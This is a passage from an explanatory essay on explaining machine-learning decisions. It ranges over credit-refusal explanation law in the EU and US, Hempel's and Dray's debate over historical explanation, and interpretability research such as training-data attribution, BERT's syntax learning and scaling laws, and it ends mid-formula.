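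Selbst and Barocas propose that developers also document how they built the model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and what they tested. Developers can be asked to defend these choices, and their reasons can help justify a decision even when the model has no short rule. This documentation is more useful to a regulator than to B, because a lender can make every choice carefully and still have a model that is wrong about her.

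Zerilli sets a lower standard. He argues that an explanation can often justify a decision without being complete or faithful to the model's inner workings, as long as it tracks what the system does and roughly resembles everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and aims. Officials already explain their decisions this way. A judge might say she was lenient because she believed the offender was sorry. Zerilli puts humans in the same class as neural networks because nobody can follow the workings of the judge's brain either.

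However, tracking is a demanding condition. "It refused her because her debts made repayment unlikely" tracks the model only if it also predicts the model's decisions about other indebted applicants. Such an explanation can leave out the mechanism, but it is still general in Schauer's sense, and the model's decisions can show that it is wrong.

### What European law requires

The main European ruling on explaining credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The company that made the assessment then gave her a score that indicated very good credit, contradicting the result that had led to the refusal. Its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data equal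 weight.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still provide an explanation even if its model is complex.

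The GDPR requires an explanation mainly so that people can contest decisions a machine has made without human involvement. The explanation must therefore be specific to the case and include the principles "actually" applied, but it need not give a general rule that would settle other cases. A plausible story that does not match the real assessment is not enough. A counterfactual may be enough, since the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

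Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those a person makes using the system's output. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The organisation that uses the system, not the developer, must provide the explanation, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. Article 86 requires reasons specific to the case and doesn't mention a general rule or a counterfactual.

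The right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed many duties for high-risk systems that year, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, but recital 40 of the amending regulation describes a delay only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions outside the delay apply from August 2026. A lender might still dispute a request made before December 2027, because the delayed sections contain the test for which systems are high-risk and the developer's duty to provide information that the lender may need for its explanation.

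### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give specific principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't set a number of reasons in its official interpretation of the regulation, but it considers more than four unlikely to help.

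The lender's reasons are specific to the case and give fairly little detail. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding "too short". It also doesn't have to give a counterfactual or a general rule.

For scoring systems, the interpretation allows several ways to choose the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose B is 5 points below the first average on income and 12 below it on debts, but 15 points below the second average on income and 10 below it on debts. A notice with one reason would name debts under the first method and income under the second, and either notice would be lawful.

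In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The accompanying circular made no exception for lenders that cannot identify the reasons themselves, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick inaccurate reasons from its sample checklist. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

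The withdrawal removed the bureau's guidance but left the Act and the regulation in place, so lenders must still give specific reasons. The CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists core changes to the rules on discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, but none to those on adverse-action notices.

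Neither these notices nor the European explanations bind the lender in the way Schauer describes. A lender can truthfully tell B that it refused her mainly because of her debts, retrain its model, and approve someone with the same figures a month later. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may limit the lender, but the duty to explain why it refused B doesn't require it to treat the next applicant the same way.

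According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. If the bank's file lists B's debts as $1,600 when she owes $1,400, she can have the figure corrected even if nobody can state the rule that the model applied to it.

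## How does a historical explanation differ from a natural-scientific one?

Philosophers argued about whether a historian can explain a war without a general law long before anyone asked the same about a lender's refusal. The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced the terms for this dispute in an 1894 lecture on history and natural science. He called an inquiry nomothetic if it looks for laws and treats each thing as an example of a type, and idiographic if it tries to describe one particular thing. A physicist who drops a stone to learn how objects fall is doing nomothetic work, while a biographer who studies Napoleon himself, rather than emperors in general, is doing idiographic work.

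Windelband's contemporary Wilhelm Dilthey had instead distinguished the two kinds of explanation by subject, nature or human life, because people also know human life from the inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband*, Windelband objected that historians do not work from inner experience alone and that introspection is a dubious method. He thought the difference lay in what the investigator wants to know, so the same object can be studied in both ways. A geologist can use Vesuvius to test a theory of how magma rises, or can reconstruct the eruption that buried Pompeii. The reconstruction will draw on the theory, which Windelband accepted because he thought idiographic work depends on general causal knowledge.

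On this view, a trained network can be studied by either method. Researchers can ask how the error of networks in general falls as they get more data, or why this network refused B. Windelband was not entirely consistent, because he often used "historical" and "idiographic" interchangeably. He also suggested that historians choose their facts by what people value. B's refusal fits that description. It interests people because she wanted a home, though a scientist may find nothing unusual in it.

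### Hempel's cracked radiator

In 1942 Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, denied that historians have their own kind of explanation. His article "The Function of General Laws in History" argued that to explain any event is to derive it from general laws together with particular conditions:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ (particular conditions)

L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ (general laws)

therefore E (the event)

Evidence has to support both the conditions and the laws. This is a covering-law explanation, so called because the laws "cover" the event.

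Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The conditions are that the car stood in the street, its iron radiator was full of water with the lid screwed on tightly, the temperature fell from 39°F in the evening to 25°F by morning, and the metal bursts at a certain pressure. The laws are that water freezes below 32°F, the pressure of water in a fixed volume rises as the water cools below 39.2°F, and the pressure rises again when the water freezes. Together with a formula for the size of the increase, these conditions and laws imply that the radiator cracked. Anyone who had known all this in the evening could have predicted it.

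History books rarely contain anything like this. Hempel thought this was because the laws are often too familiar to mention and are hard to state precisely without making them false. Karl Popper, who had proposed a similar model in 1935, gave an example of a law too familiar to mention. He thought that anyone who explains the 1772 partition of Poland by the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria is assuming that when two armies are about equally well armed and led, one that is hugely outnumbered never wins.

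Hempel called the usual historical account an explanation sketch, a rough indication of the relevant laws and conditions that further research would have to fill in. An account of why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California mentions drought and sandstorms, but it leaves out the law, which he suggested is that "populations will tend to migrate to regions which offer better living conditions". By the same standard, "the model refused B because of her debts" is a sketch. A full explanation would add B's figures and the rule that the model applied to them.

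### A law that fits only Louis XIV

William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), tested Hempel's claim on an ordinary historical statement, that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. In the chapter *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, he imagines a logician trying to make a historian admit to the law behind it. The exchange runs roughly like this:

| The logician's proposed law | The historian's objection |
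|---|---|
| Rulers whose policies harm their subjects become unpopular. | Not any harmful policy would have done it. These were foreign wars, religious persecution and a parasitic court. |
| Rulers with those three policies become unpopular. | Some of Louis's policies also failed, and people could see that they were his own. |
| Rulers with those three policies become unpopular if the policies fail and people blame the ruler. | He also did nothing to distract people, such as providing bread and circuses. |
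| Any ruler whose policies and situation exactly match Louis XIV's becomes unpopular. | None. |

The logician can accommodate every objection this way, and after enough rounds it would be unreasonable for the historian to keep objecting. But the resulting law may have only one case. If no other ruler fits it, all the evidence for the law is evidence about Louis, so the law cannot support the original statement. Dray describes such a law as the historian's own inference put into general terms. By accepting it, the historian commits to drawing the same conclusion from the same facts in future, but discovers nothing about rulers.

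Counting bits also shows why such a law adds nothing. Suppose half of all rulers meet each qualification, independently of the other qualifications. Ten qualifications then narrow 1,024 rulers down to one. Picking one ruler from a numbered list of 1,024 also takes ten bits, so the ten qualifications do no more than identify Louis XIV.

A description of a loan model gets worse in the same way if it adds a separate clause for every departure from the 36% rule. A clause with so many conditions that it fits only C explains no more than an entry reading "C: approve".

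The logician might defend the law by making it vaguer or weaker. The vaguer the law, the harder it is to imagine anything it rules out. A weaker law, that such rulers usually become unpopular, is easier to accept, but Dray doubts that it explains Louis's case, because it would have fitted just as well if he had been popular. Saying that the 36% rule is right nine times in ten has the same weakness as an explanation of one applicant's result.

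Unlike a historian studying Louis, a researcher can test C's clause by inventing thousands of applicants who share its ten characteristics and differ in every other respect. If the model approves them all, the clause is a narrow but genuine law of its behaviour, even though nobody else in the file meets it. If it approves only some, the clause merely identifies C. Dray's argument therefore has less force against laws about a model than against laws about real borrowers, on whom researchers cannot run this test.

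Dray also thought that historians and scientists use general words differently. An astronomer may explain an eclipse simply as an eclipse, but a historian who calls the events of 1789 a revolution usually wants to know why they took a different course from other revolutions. A regulator who asks what makes a lender refuse people is like the astronomer, while B is like the historian because she wants to know why she was treated differently from C.

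### Steps that need no further explanation

Dray's own proposal starts with a car engine that seizes up. The mechanic blames a leak in the oil reservoir. An assistant who knows about engines understands at once, but the owner doesn't, and garage records showing that every leak had led to a seizure wouldn't help. The owner needs to know the steps in between. Oil ran out through the hole, so none reached the cylinder. The dry piston heated the cylinder walls as it rubbed against them, and the hot metal expanded and locked.

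Dray calls this the model of the continuous series. The series explains the seizure because the listener accepts each step without asking for a further reason. The steps only have to be small enough for that listener, and a listener who asks why dry metal heats up is asking a new question.

A regularity can therefore be perfectly reliable and still not explain an event. An anchor for B's refusal resembles the garage records, because it lets us predict what the model will do with such applicants but doesn't show how the model reaches that decision. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues traced inside a language model, resembles the mechanic's account.

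Michael Scriven argued in his 1959 essay "Truisms as the Grounds for Historical Explanations" that historians rely on generalisations about what normally happens, which are not strict laws. Elsewhere he gives the example of a man who bumps a table with his knee, upsets a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. The man is surer of what caused the stain than of any exact law about knees, tables and bottles. If somebody challenges him, he can answer with the truism that a hard enough knock normally upsets a bottle.

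"Normally" implies that any exception has a special reason. If the bottle stays upright because someone has glued it down, the truism still holds, but an exception without such a reason counts against it. "The model normally refuses people with debts above 36%" is therefore more informative than "it refuses nine in ten of them", because it implies that C's approval has a special reason, which could be her savings. But the word is justified only if such reasons can be found. Where a model's exceptions come from thousands of small interactions that nobody can name, using "normally" hides a list of exceptions that may be as long as the model.

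*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on Dray's book, criticizes him for worrying so much about covering laws returning to history that he left his more fruitful ideas undeveloped. If the test of a step in a continuous series is that the listener has no more questions, a false story can pass as easily as a true one. So even a convincing series needs testing, as Lindsey and colleagues tested the path through Texas.

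### The covering-law theorist's best answer

A defender of Hempel can ask why the car's owner accepts that a dry piston heats up. The reason is presumably that rubbing dry metal always produces heat. Each step in the series is then an instance of a law, even if no law covers the whole series. Hempel's radiator example works this way, since it needs only laws about water, pressure and iron, not a law about radiators. Familiar processes can combine in a new way to produce an event that has never happened before.

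General knowledge also seems necessary for telling causes from coincidences. Louis XIV wore shoes with red heels and waged expensive wars. Historians blame the wars rather than the shoes for his unpopularity because they know from other cases what people resent. The uniqueness of historical events doesn't rule out laws either. Hempel pointed out that nobody, in physics or in history, explains every feature of an event; the deduction about the radiator, for example, leaves out the colour of the car.

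Dray anticipated much of this. He replied that a law about pistons helps to explain the seizure but doesn't cover it, and that the event it does cover, the heating, isn't explained by it. Laws used this way therefore don't explain an event by covering it, as the covering-law theory requires. He also saw no reason why every component of a revolution should follow a law, and the logician and the historian could have the same argument again about each one. Even a historian who had a law for every factor, such as "defeat tends to make rulers unpopular", would still have to judge when the factors together were enough.

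*Hempel after 70 years* (2012) agrees with Dray that historians have few, if any, general laws to draw on. Generalisations such as "people act out of self-interest" or "people follow charismatic leaders" are true of some people some of the time, and those about wars and revolutions are no better. The essay recommends looking for mechanisms instead, as Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly do in *Dynamics of Contention*. They find competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, but expect such mechanisms to combine differently and so produce different outcomes.

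An explanation can use general parts that combine in a way specific to the case. The Llama models' arithmetic may be an example, since Naganna and colleagues found that some of the same neurons were involved whether a problem was presented in symbols, words or code. An investigator who had identified all of those neurons would still have to work out how they combined on a given sum.

The covering-law answer is far stronger for a network's decisions than for a king's. Every step inside a network is a calculation, so anyone with the weights and the input can derive the output exactly. Arithmetic is not an empirical law, so a strict follower of Hempel would add the premise that the computer's circuits carry out the arithmetic correctly. The trained function even provides the rule that Dray's historian lacked, because it determines when any combination of factors is enough to produce a given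 output.

Yet this derivation leaves most people understanding no more than the car's owner did at the start. A printout of the orbit network's calculations would list every step without making any of them intelligible. So a covering-law explanation of a network's output is nearly always available in principle, but it is harder to tell whether a much shorter one exists.

### Three meanings of "historical"

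Someone who says that a trained model needs a historical explanation could mean any of these:

- Its behaviour is a sum of particulars, with no short description that covers most of it.
- The way it arose explains why it behaves as it does.
- People can understand it only through a narrative, a series of steps that they can follow.

Whether a system follows a general rule is independent of whether its behaviour needs a historical explanation, though the two are easily confused. British drivers follow one short rule across the whole road network, which is to keep left, and only history explains why it is the left. Swedish drivers also kept left until 3 September 1967, when the country switched to the right, and the new rule is just as simple. Similarly, a neural network can apply a single formula for addition while the particular frequencies it uses depend on accidents in its training.

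The history of a collection of particulars may also explain little about it. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits. No rule shortens the list, and knowing that an electronic device generated it does not explain why a given digit is 7 and not 3, nor would any other story about its past make the list easier to understand.

A complete account of how something arose also differs from a narrative about it. Rumelhart and McClelland's network was given a verb 79,900 times during training, and a full log would record what happened to every weight each time. The log would account completely for how the network arose, but nobody could follow it. The familiar story of how the network came to produce "comed" leaves out nearly everything in the log.

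A narrative can also leave out how its subject was made. The mechanic's account begins with the leak and omits how the factory built the engine. The path from Dallas to Austin describes a single run of a language model and leaves out its training.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. A lender who finds 300 unexplained exceptions in a model has reason to doubt that a short rule describes it, but would need experiments on training to find out whether particular past cases produced those exceptions.

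### What philosophers expect to find in networks

David Weinberger, a technology writer trained as a philosopher, argues in "Learn from Machine Learning" (*Aeon*, 2021) that machine-learning models succeed by working with huge numbers of interacting particulars instead of reducing them to general principles. He draws the idiographic lesson that people should take particulars more seriously and expect less from laws.

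If Weinberger is right, forcing an accurate model into a few rules should usually make it much less accurate, and the exceptions should matter more as models improve. Image classification fits this expectation, since removing memorised photographs made classifiers worse. Rearrest prediction doesn't, because short rules did about as well as COMPAS. Weinberger's inference from models to the world is even less secure, because a model can succeed without finding a law that exists. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits that all followed Newton's law, but it had not found the law.

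Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher come close to the opposite view in "What Is Interpretability?" (2021). They argue that four standard accounts of scientific explanation, including Hempel's and two based on causes and mechanisms, all apply to neural networks. In their view, a more complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. Interpretation, they say, is the separate task of turning an explanation into one that people understand more easily.

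They should therefore predict that every network can be explained, whatever its size, and that any failure to explain one will be a failure of interpretation. The step-by-step derivation of an output supports their view. But every network has such a derivation, so the prediction would hold equally well for a network that resembles a theory and for one that is a huge list of exceptions.

In "The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Andrés Páez argues that the traditional standard of explanation does not suit machine learning, because it requires an explanation to be true and many models cannot meet that condition. He would rather aim for understanding, which people can gain from a simpler model that only approximates the original, much as passengers find their way with an underground map that gets the distances wrong.

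Páez's view implies that if an account of a complex model is short enough to use, it will be wrong somewhere, but that a good approximation will still help people work with the model. The attribution graphs fit the first prediction, since they lose detail as researchers prune them. To test the second, researchers would have to measure whether people predict or correct the model better when they have the approximation. His dispute with Erasmus and colleagues is partly about the meaning of "explanation", because they count a derivation as an explanation even if nobody can follow it. The garage assistant and the car's owner would disagree in the same way about whether "there's a leak" explains anything.

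In a 2025 companion to *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more boldly that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On their view, an investigator would uncover an explanation already formed during training, whereas Páez's investigator would construct a useful substitute.

On their view, when a network does well on new kinds of case, researchers should be able to find the structure responsible and predictably change the network's behaviour by editing that structure. The network that adds on a clock face is the best example so far. Liu and colleagues' orbit network also offers some support, although it contained Kepler's ellipse rather than Newton's force. It would count against their view if a network handled new kinds of case well but a long search inside it found only separate responses to separate cases. They could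 reply that the researchers had searched with the wrong concepts, as happened with the networks that multiply modulo a prime.

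## What is explained by a model's training history, and what by general laws of learning?

A researcher who finds an orderly structure inside a finished network can easily be wrong about what it does. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, compares this mistake to the stories people told about animals before Darwin. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans used to admire a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest for being a good host. Naturalists saw that the bird was the victim of a parasite only once they asked how the cuckoo's habits had evolved. Saphra defends one sense of "historical explanation", the claim that a network's origin explains why it behaves as it does.

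### Structures without a function

Like the human tailbone, a structure in a network may have lost the function it had earlier in training, or it may be a side effect that never had a function. It may also have mattered only because something else needed it in order to develop. Someone who looks only at the final weights can't tell these cases apart.

For example, language models tend to represent two words more similarly if the words are grammatically close, which suggests that the models analyse grammar. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are grammatically close and also occur together far more often than "uncle" and "football" do, so frequency alone could produce the similarity. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build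 them from familiar short phrases.

Switching off part of a finished network gives better evidence of what that part does than looking at it, but it can also mislead. As Saphra explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), a neuron may interact with so much of the network that disabling it does damage for reasons unrelated to its supposed function. Her example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. They look essential, but performance improves when researchers stop a network from developing them.

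Saphra recommends repeating every analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. If a structure produces an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. This is only a first test, since some third change could cause both, and Saphra accepts that causal claims require an intervention. The test is also hard to apply to the most widely used models, because companies rarely release checkpoints and even more rarely release several training runs.

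### How BERT learned grammar

Saphra and her co-authors used both checkpoints and an intervention in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). They trained versions of BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. They ran each kind of training with three seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

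Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads in these models link words to their grammatical partners. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by treating the strongest links as guesses about grammar and counting how many were right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 0.5.

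In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and the BLiMP score jumped only after that. Between these two rises, the network became more complex by several measures, although it grew simpler for most of training. Chen and colleagues describe this interval as a memorisation phase, in which the network rapidly acquired information.

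The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. Across seeds, however, networks with more of the structure were not better at language, so it could still have been a side effect. To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words i and j in a sentence, and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalises the network for linking grammatical partners, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives average results after 100,000 steps, including scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks for which they trained the networks further:

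| Attention structure | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The penalty lowered the BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67, and the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. This is good evidence that the structure matters, unlike the neurons that respond only to cats. But 0.67 is still well above chance, and Chen and colleagues accept that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages the network from using some of the most informative words in the sentence, so part of the damage may come from the lost information. Rewarding the structure did not improve grammar at all and made the other scores much worse.

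The networks under a constant penalty also improved suddenly, at about 6,000 steps, apparently because of a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty at 3,000 steps, before this improvement, gave slightly better results than ordinary training, though the advantage faded in longer runs. When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on for much longer, the network never developed the usual structure. Lifting it in the middle of the sudden improvement gave the worst results. A few thousand early steps therefore changed which strategy the network ended up with.

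Saphra has a similar worry about easy training data. She told Quanta Magazine that a model that learns the easy solution right away may then start memorising exceptions, which could make it perform worse on new inputs. If she is right, whether a model contains a general rule depends partly on the order in which it learned things.

### Tracing an output to training examples

The BERT experiment explains a general ability. To explain a single output, researchers can ask which training examples contributed to it, which is the aim of training-data attribution. The usual definition of an example's influence is the change in the output if the model had trained without that example. Retraining a large model once for each example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the change instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula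 from statistics for this purpose:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the case to explain, and L is the loss on a single case. Each part has a separate job:

- ∇L(z), the gradient, lists how much the loss on z would change if each weight increased slightly. It gives the direction in which z pushed the weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way, so multiplying by H⁻¹ enlarges the push. Where the loss curves sharply, it shrinks the push.
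- ∇L(z′) converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the loss on z′.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in loss if z is removed. A positive value means the model would do worse on z′ without z.

For example, suppose a lender's model has one weight, the number of late payments it predicts for every borrower, and the loss is half the squared error. The best prediction is the average, which is 2 for a file of 100 borrowers. One of them made 11 late payments, so the gradient for that borrower is 2 − 11 = −9. For a new borrower with no late payments the gradient is 2, and H is 1. The influence is 2 × 1 × (−9) = −18, so removing the old borrower should change the loss on the new one by −18/100 = −0.18. The actual change, after recalculating the average without the old borrower, is −0.178.

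The estimate is much less reliable for neural networks. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction, and networks usually violate this assumption. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, or 4 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with two billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method ignores curvature and compares the two gradients.

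### A model written as a sum over its examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a more general connection between a model's output and its training data. A kernel machine stores training examples and judges a new case by its similarity to each of them. Domingos showed that gradient descent with very small steps always produces a model of the form

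y(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where b is the output of the untrained model for x, and the sum covers all the training examples. K measures how similarly the output for x and the output for xᵢ responded to changes in the weights, added up over the whole of training. The number aᵢ reflects how strongly the loss pushed on the output for example i along the way.

Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorise their data and compare new cases with it. A model that follows a short rule can be described the same way, so this conclusion does not settle whether a network has learned a rule or a list of cases. Suppose a model computes a borrower's debt limit as w × income, with w starting at 0. It trains on two examples, an income of $1,000 with a limit of $360 and an income of $2,000 with a limit of $720, until w reaches 0.36. Domingos's form adds up a contribution from each training example.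 Here the first contributes 7.2% of a new applicant's income and the second 28.8%, so an applicant earning $10,000 gets a limit of $720 + $2,880 = $3,600. Although this sum refers to two particular borrowers, the model applies the same 36% rule to any income.

Any generality the model has is in K. Two very different inputs count as similar if the model handles them with the same weights. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be any distance apart and still be close by this measure. He also notes that aᵢ and b change with x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each stored example a fixed weight. Because K depends on every step of training, writing a network in this form takes far more space than writing out its weights. The result applies equally to a network that has memorised a table of sums and one that has learned to add, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

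### Removing the data and checking

An attribution predicts how a model would change if some of its training data were removed, so researchers can test it by removing the data and retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random sets of 1% of the training examples and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. For an image classifier, the average correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they trained further on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

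MAGIC avoids approximating H by calculating how each example's weight affects the output through every step of the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation for an output can be used to predict how that output would change if any set of examples were removed. The method requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, and many standard training procedures need adjusting to meet this requirement.

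Ilyas and Engstrom also kept the seed fixed, so their results describe what one particular model would have done with different training data. When the seed varies, part of the output depends on chance, and no attribution method can predict that part. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that the effect of removing one example is so noisy that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models, 51 with each of 50 seeds, to check the removal of just 50 examples from the training data for a small version of GPT-2.

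Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat this randomness as part of what attribution should predict. In a small regression, they found that removing one example hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Someone who looked only at averages would have judged that example unimportant.

Predicting the loss is also different from finding examples that make sense as reasons. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checking whether influence scores picked out the sentences responsible. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method and the task. They also cite a 2025 study of two larger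 models, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers filter or reweight the data.

Part of the difficulty may be that many outputs don't depend on any particular example. In a 2024 experiment described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that attribution gets worse when the data contain redundant examples. Attribution should therefore work best on the rare cases in Feldman's long-tail argument, where a single example can determine the output, and be least informative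 where thousands of examples support one rule.

### A hundred copies of one model

A network's random seed can matter a great deal even when it has no visible effect on ordinary tests. R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020). They took one trained copy of BERT and trained it further, in 100 separate runs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

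The models' accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model can do well on the ordinary test by assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. Some models evidently relied on this heuristic much more than others, but the ordinary test could not show which ones.

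Saphra and co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different random seeds fall into clusters, and that a model's cluster helps predict how it handles new kinds of input. Checkpoints showed that the most typical members of each cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so those in the worse cluster were not simply models that hadn't finished learning. Some other models did move to the better cluster. According to The Gradient essay, the most typical members had become trapped in one way of solving the task.

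If a loan model's decision about a retired farmer depends on the random seed used in training, a complete explanation of his refusal has to include which seed the lender happened to use.

### The case for general laws

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that training also follows general laws and that researchers are beginning to find them. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and point to five kinds of evidence:

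- **Solvable cases.** Theorists can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. Networks without non-linear steps, for example, learn the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest.
- **Limits.** A network becomes easier to describe if one imagines infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many particles.
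- **Empirical laws.** Some overall measurements, such as the loss, follow simple formulas.
- **Training settings.** Researchers can predict the effects of some settings. If they double both the size of each training step and the number of examples per step, for instance, training often follows nearly the same course.
- **Universal behaviour.** Different designs often learn similar things. Given the same random noise, several image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures.

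The work on limits also helps to interpret Domingos's result. An extremely wide network can learn in either of two ways, depending on how large its output is at the start. In the "lazy" regime, its internal features, and therefore K, hardly change, so the network really does compare new cases with old ones using a fixed measure of similarity. In the "rich" regime, training changes the features and K with them. For some tasks with a simple hidden structure, theorists have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples than methods with a fixed K. So we can ask whether a network just compares cases more precisely by asking how much its features changed during training.

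When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at once, the sharpness of the loss (its steepest curvature) typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays there. This empirical law holds for several architectures and step sizes. Near a minimum with curvature s, each training step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs, so steps stop getting closer to the minimum once s reaches 2/η. With η = 0.01, that boundary is 200. At s = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. At s = 210, the factor is −1.1, so each step ends up farther away.

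Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Researchers in learning mechanics look for equations that describe averages over many weights or examples, while interpretability researchers identify the parts of a trained network and what they do. Simon and colleagues see the two fields as complementary and, like Saphra, hope that a theory of training can do for interpretability what evolution does for biology. Their programme and Saphra's both study training, but learning mechanics leaves out most of what is particular to one network.

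The paper is a forecast as well as a summary of results, and its authors work in the field they are promoting. They list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some definite kind of complexity, which, if true, would explain the bias toward simple functions. They also concede that whether two networks have similar representations can depend on how one measures similarity. Agreement between image generators doesn't contradict McCoy's results, because networks can agree where the data determine the answer and still differ where the data leave it open.

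### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used formula to language models in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

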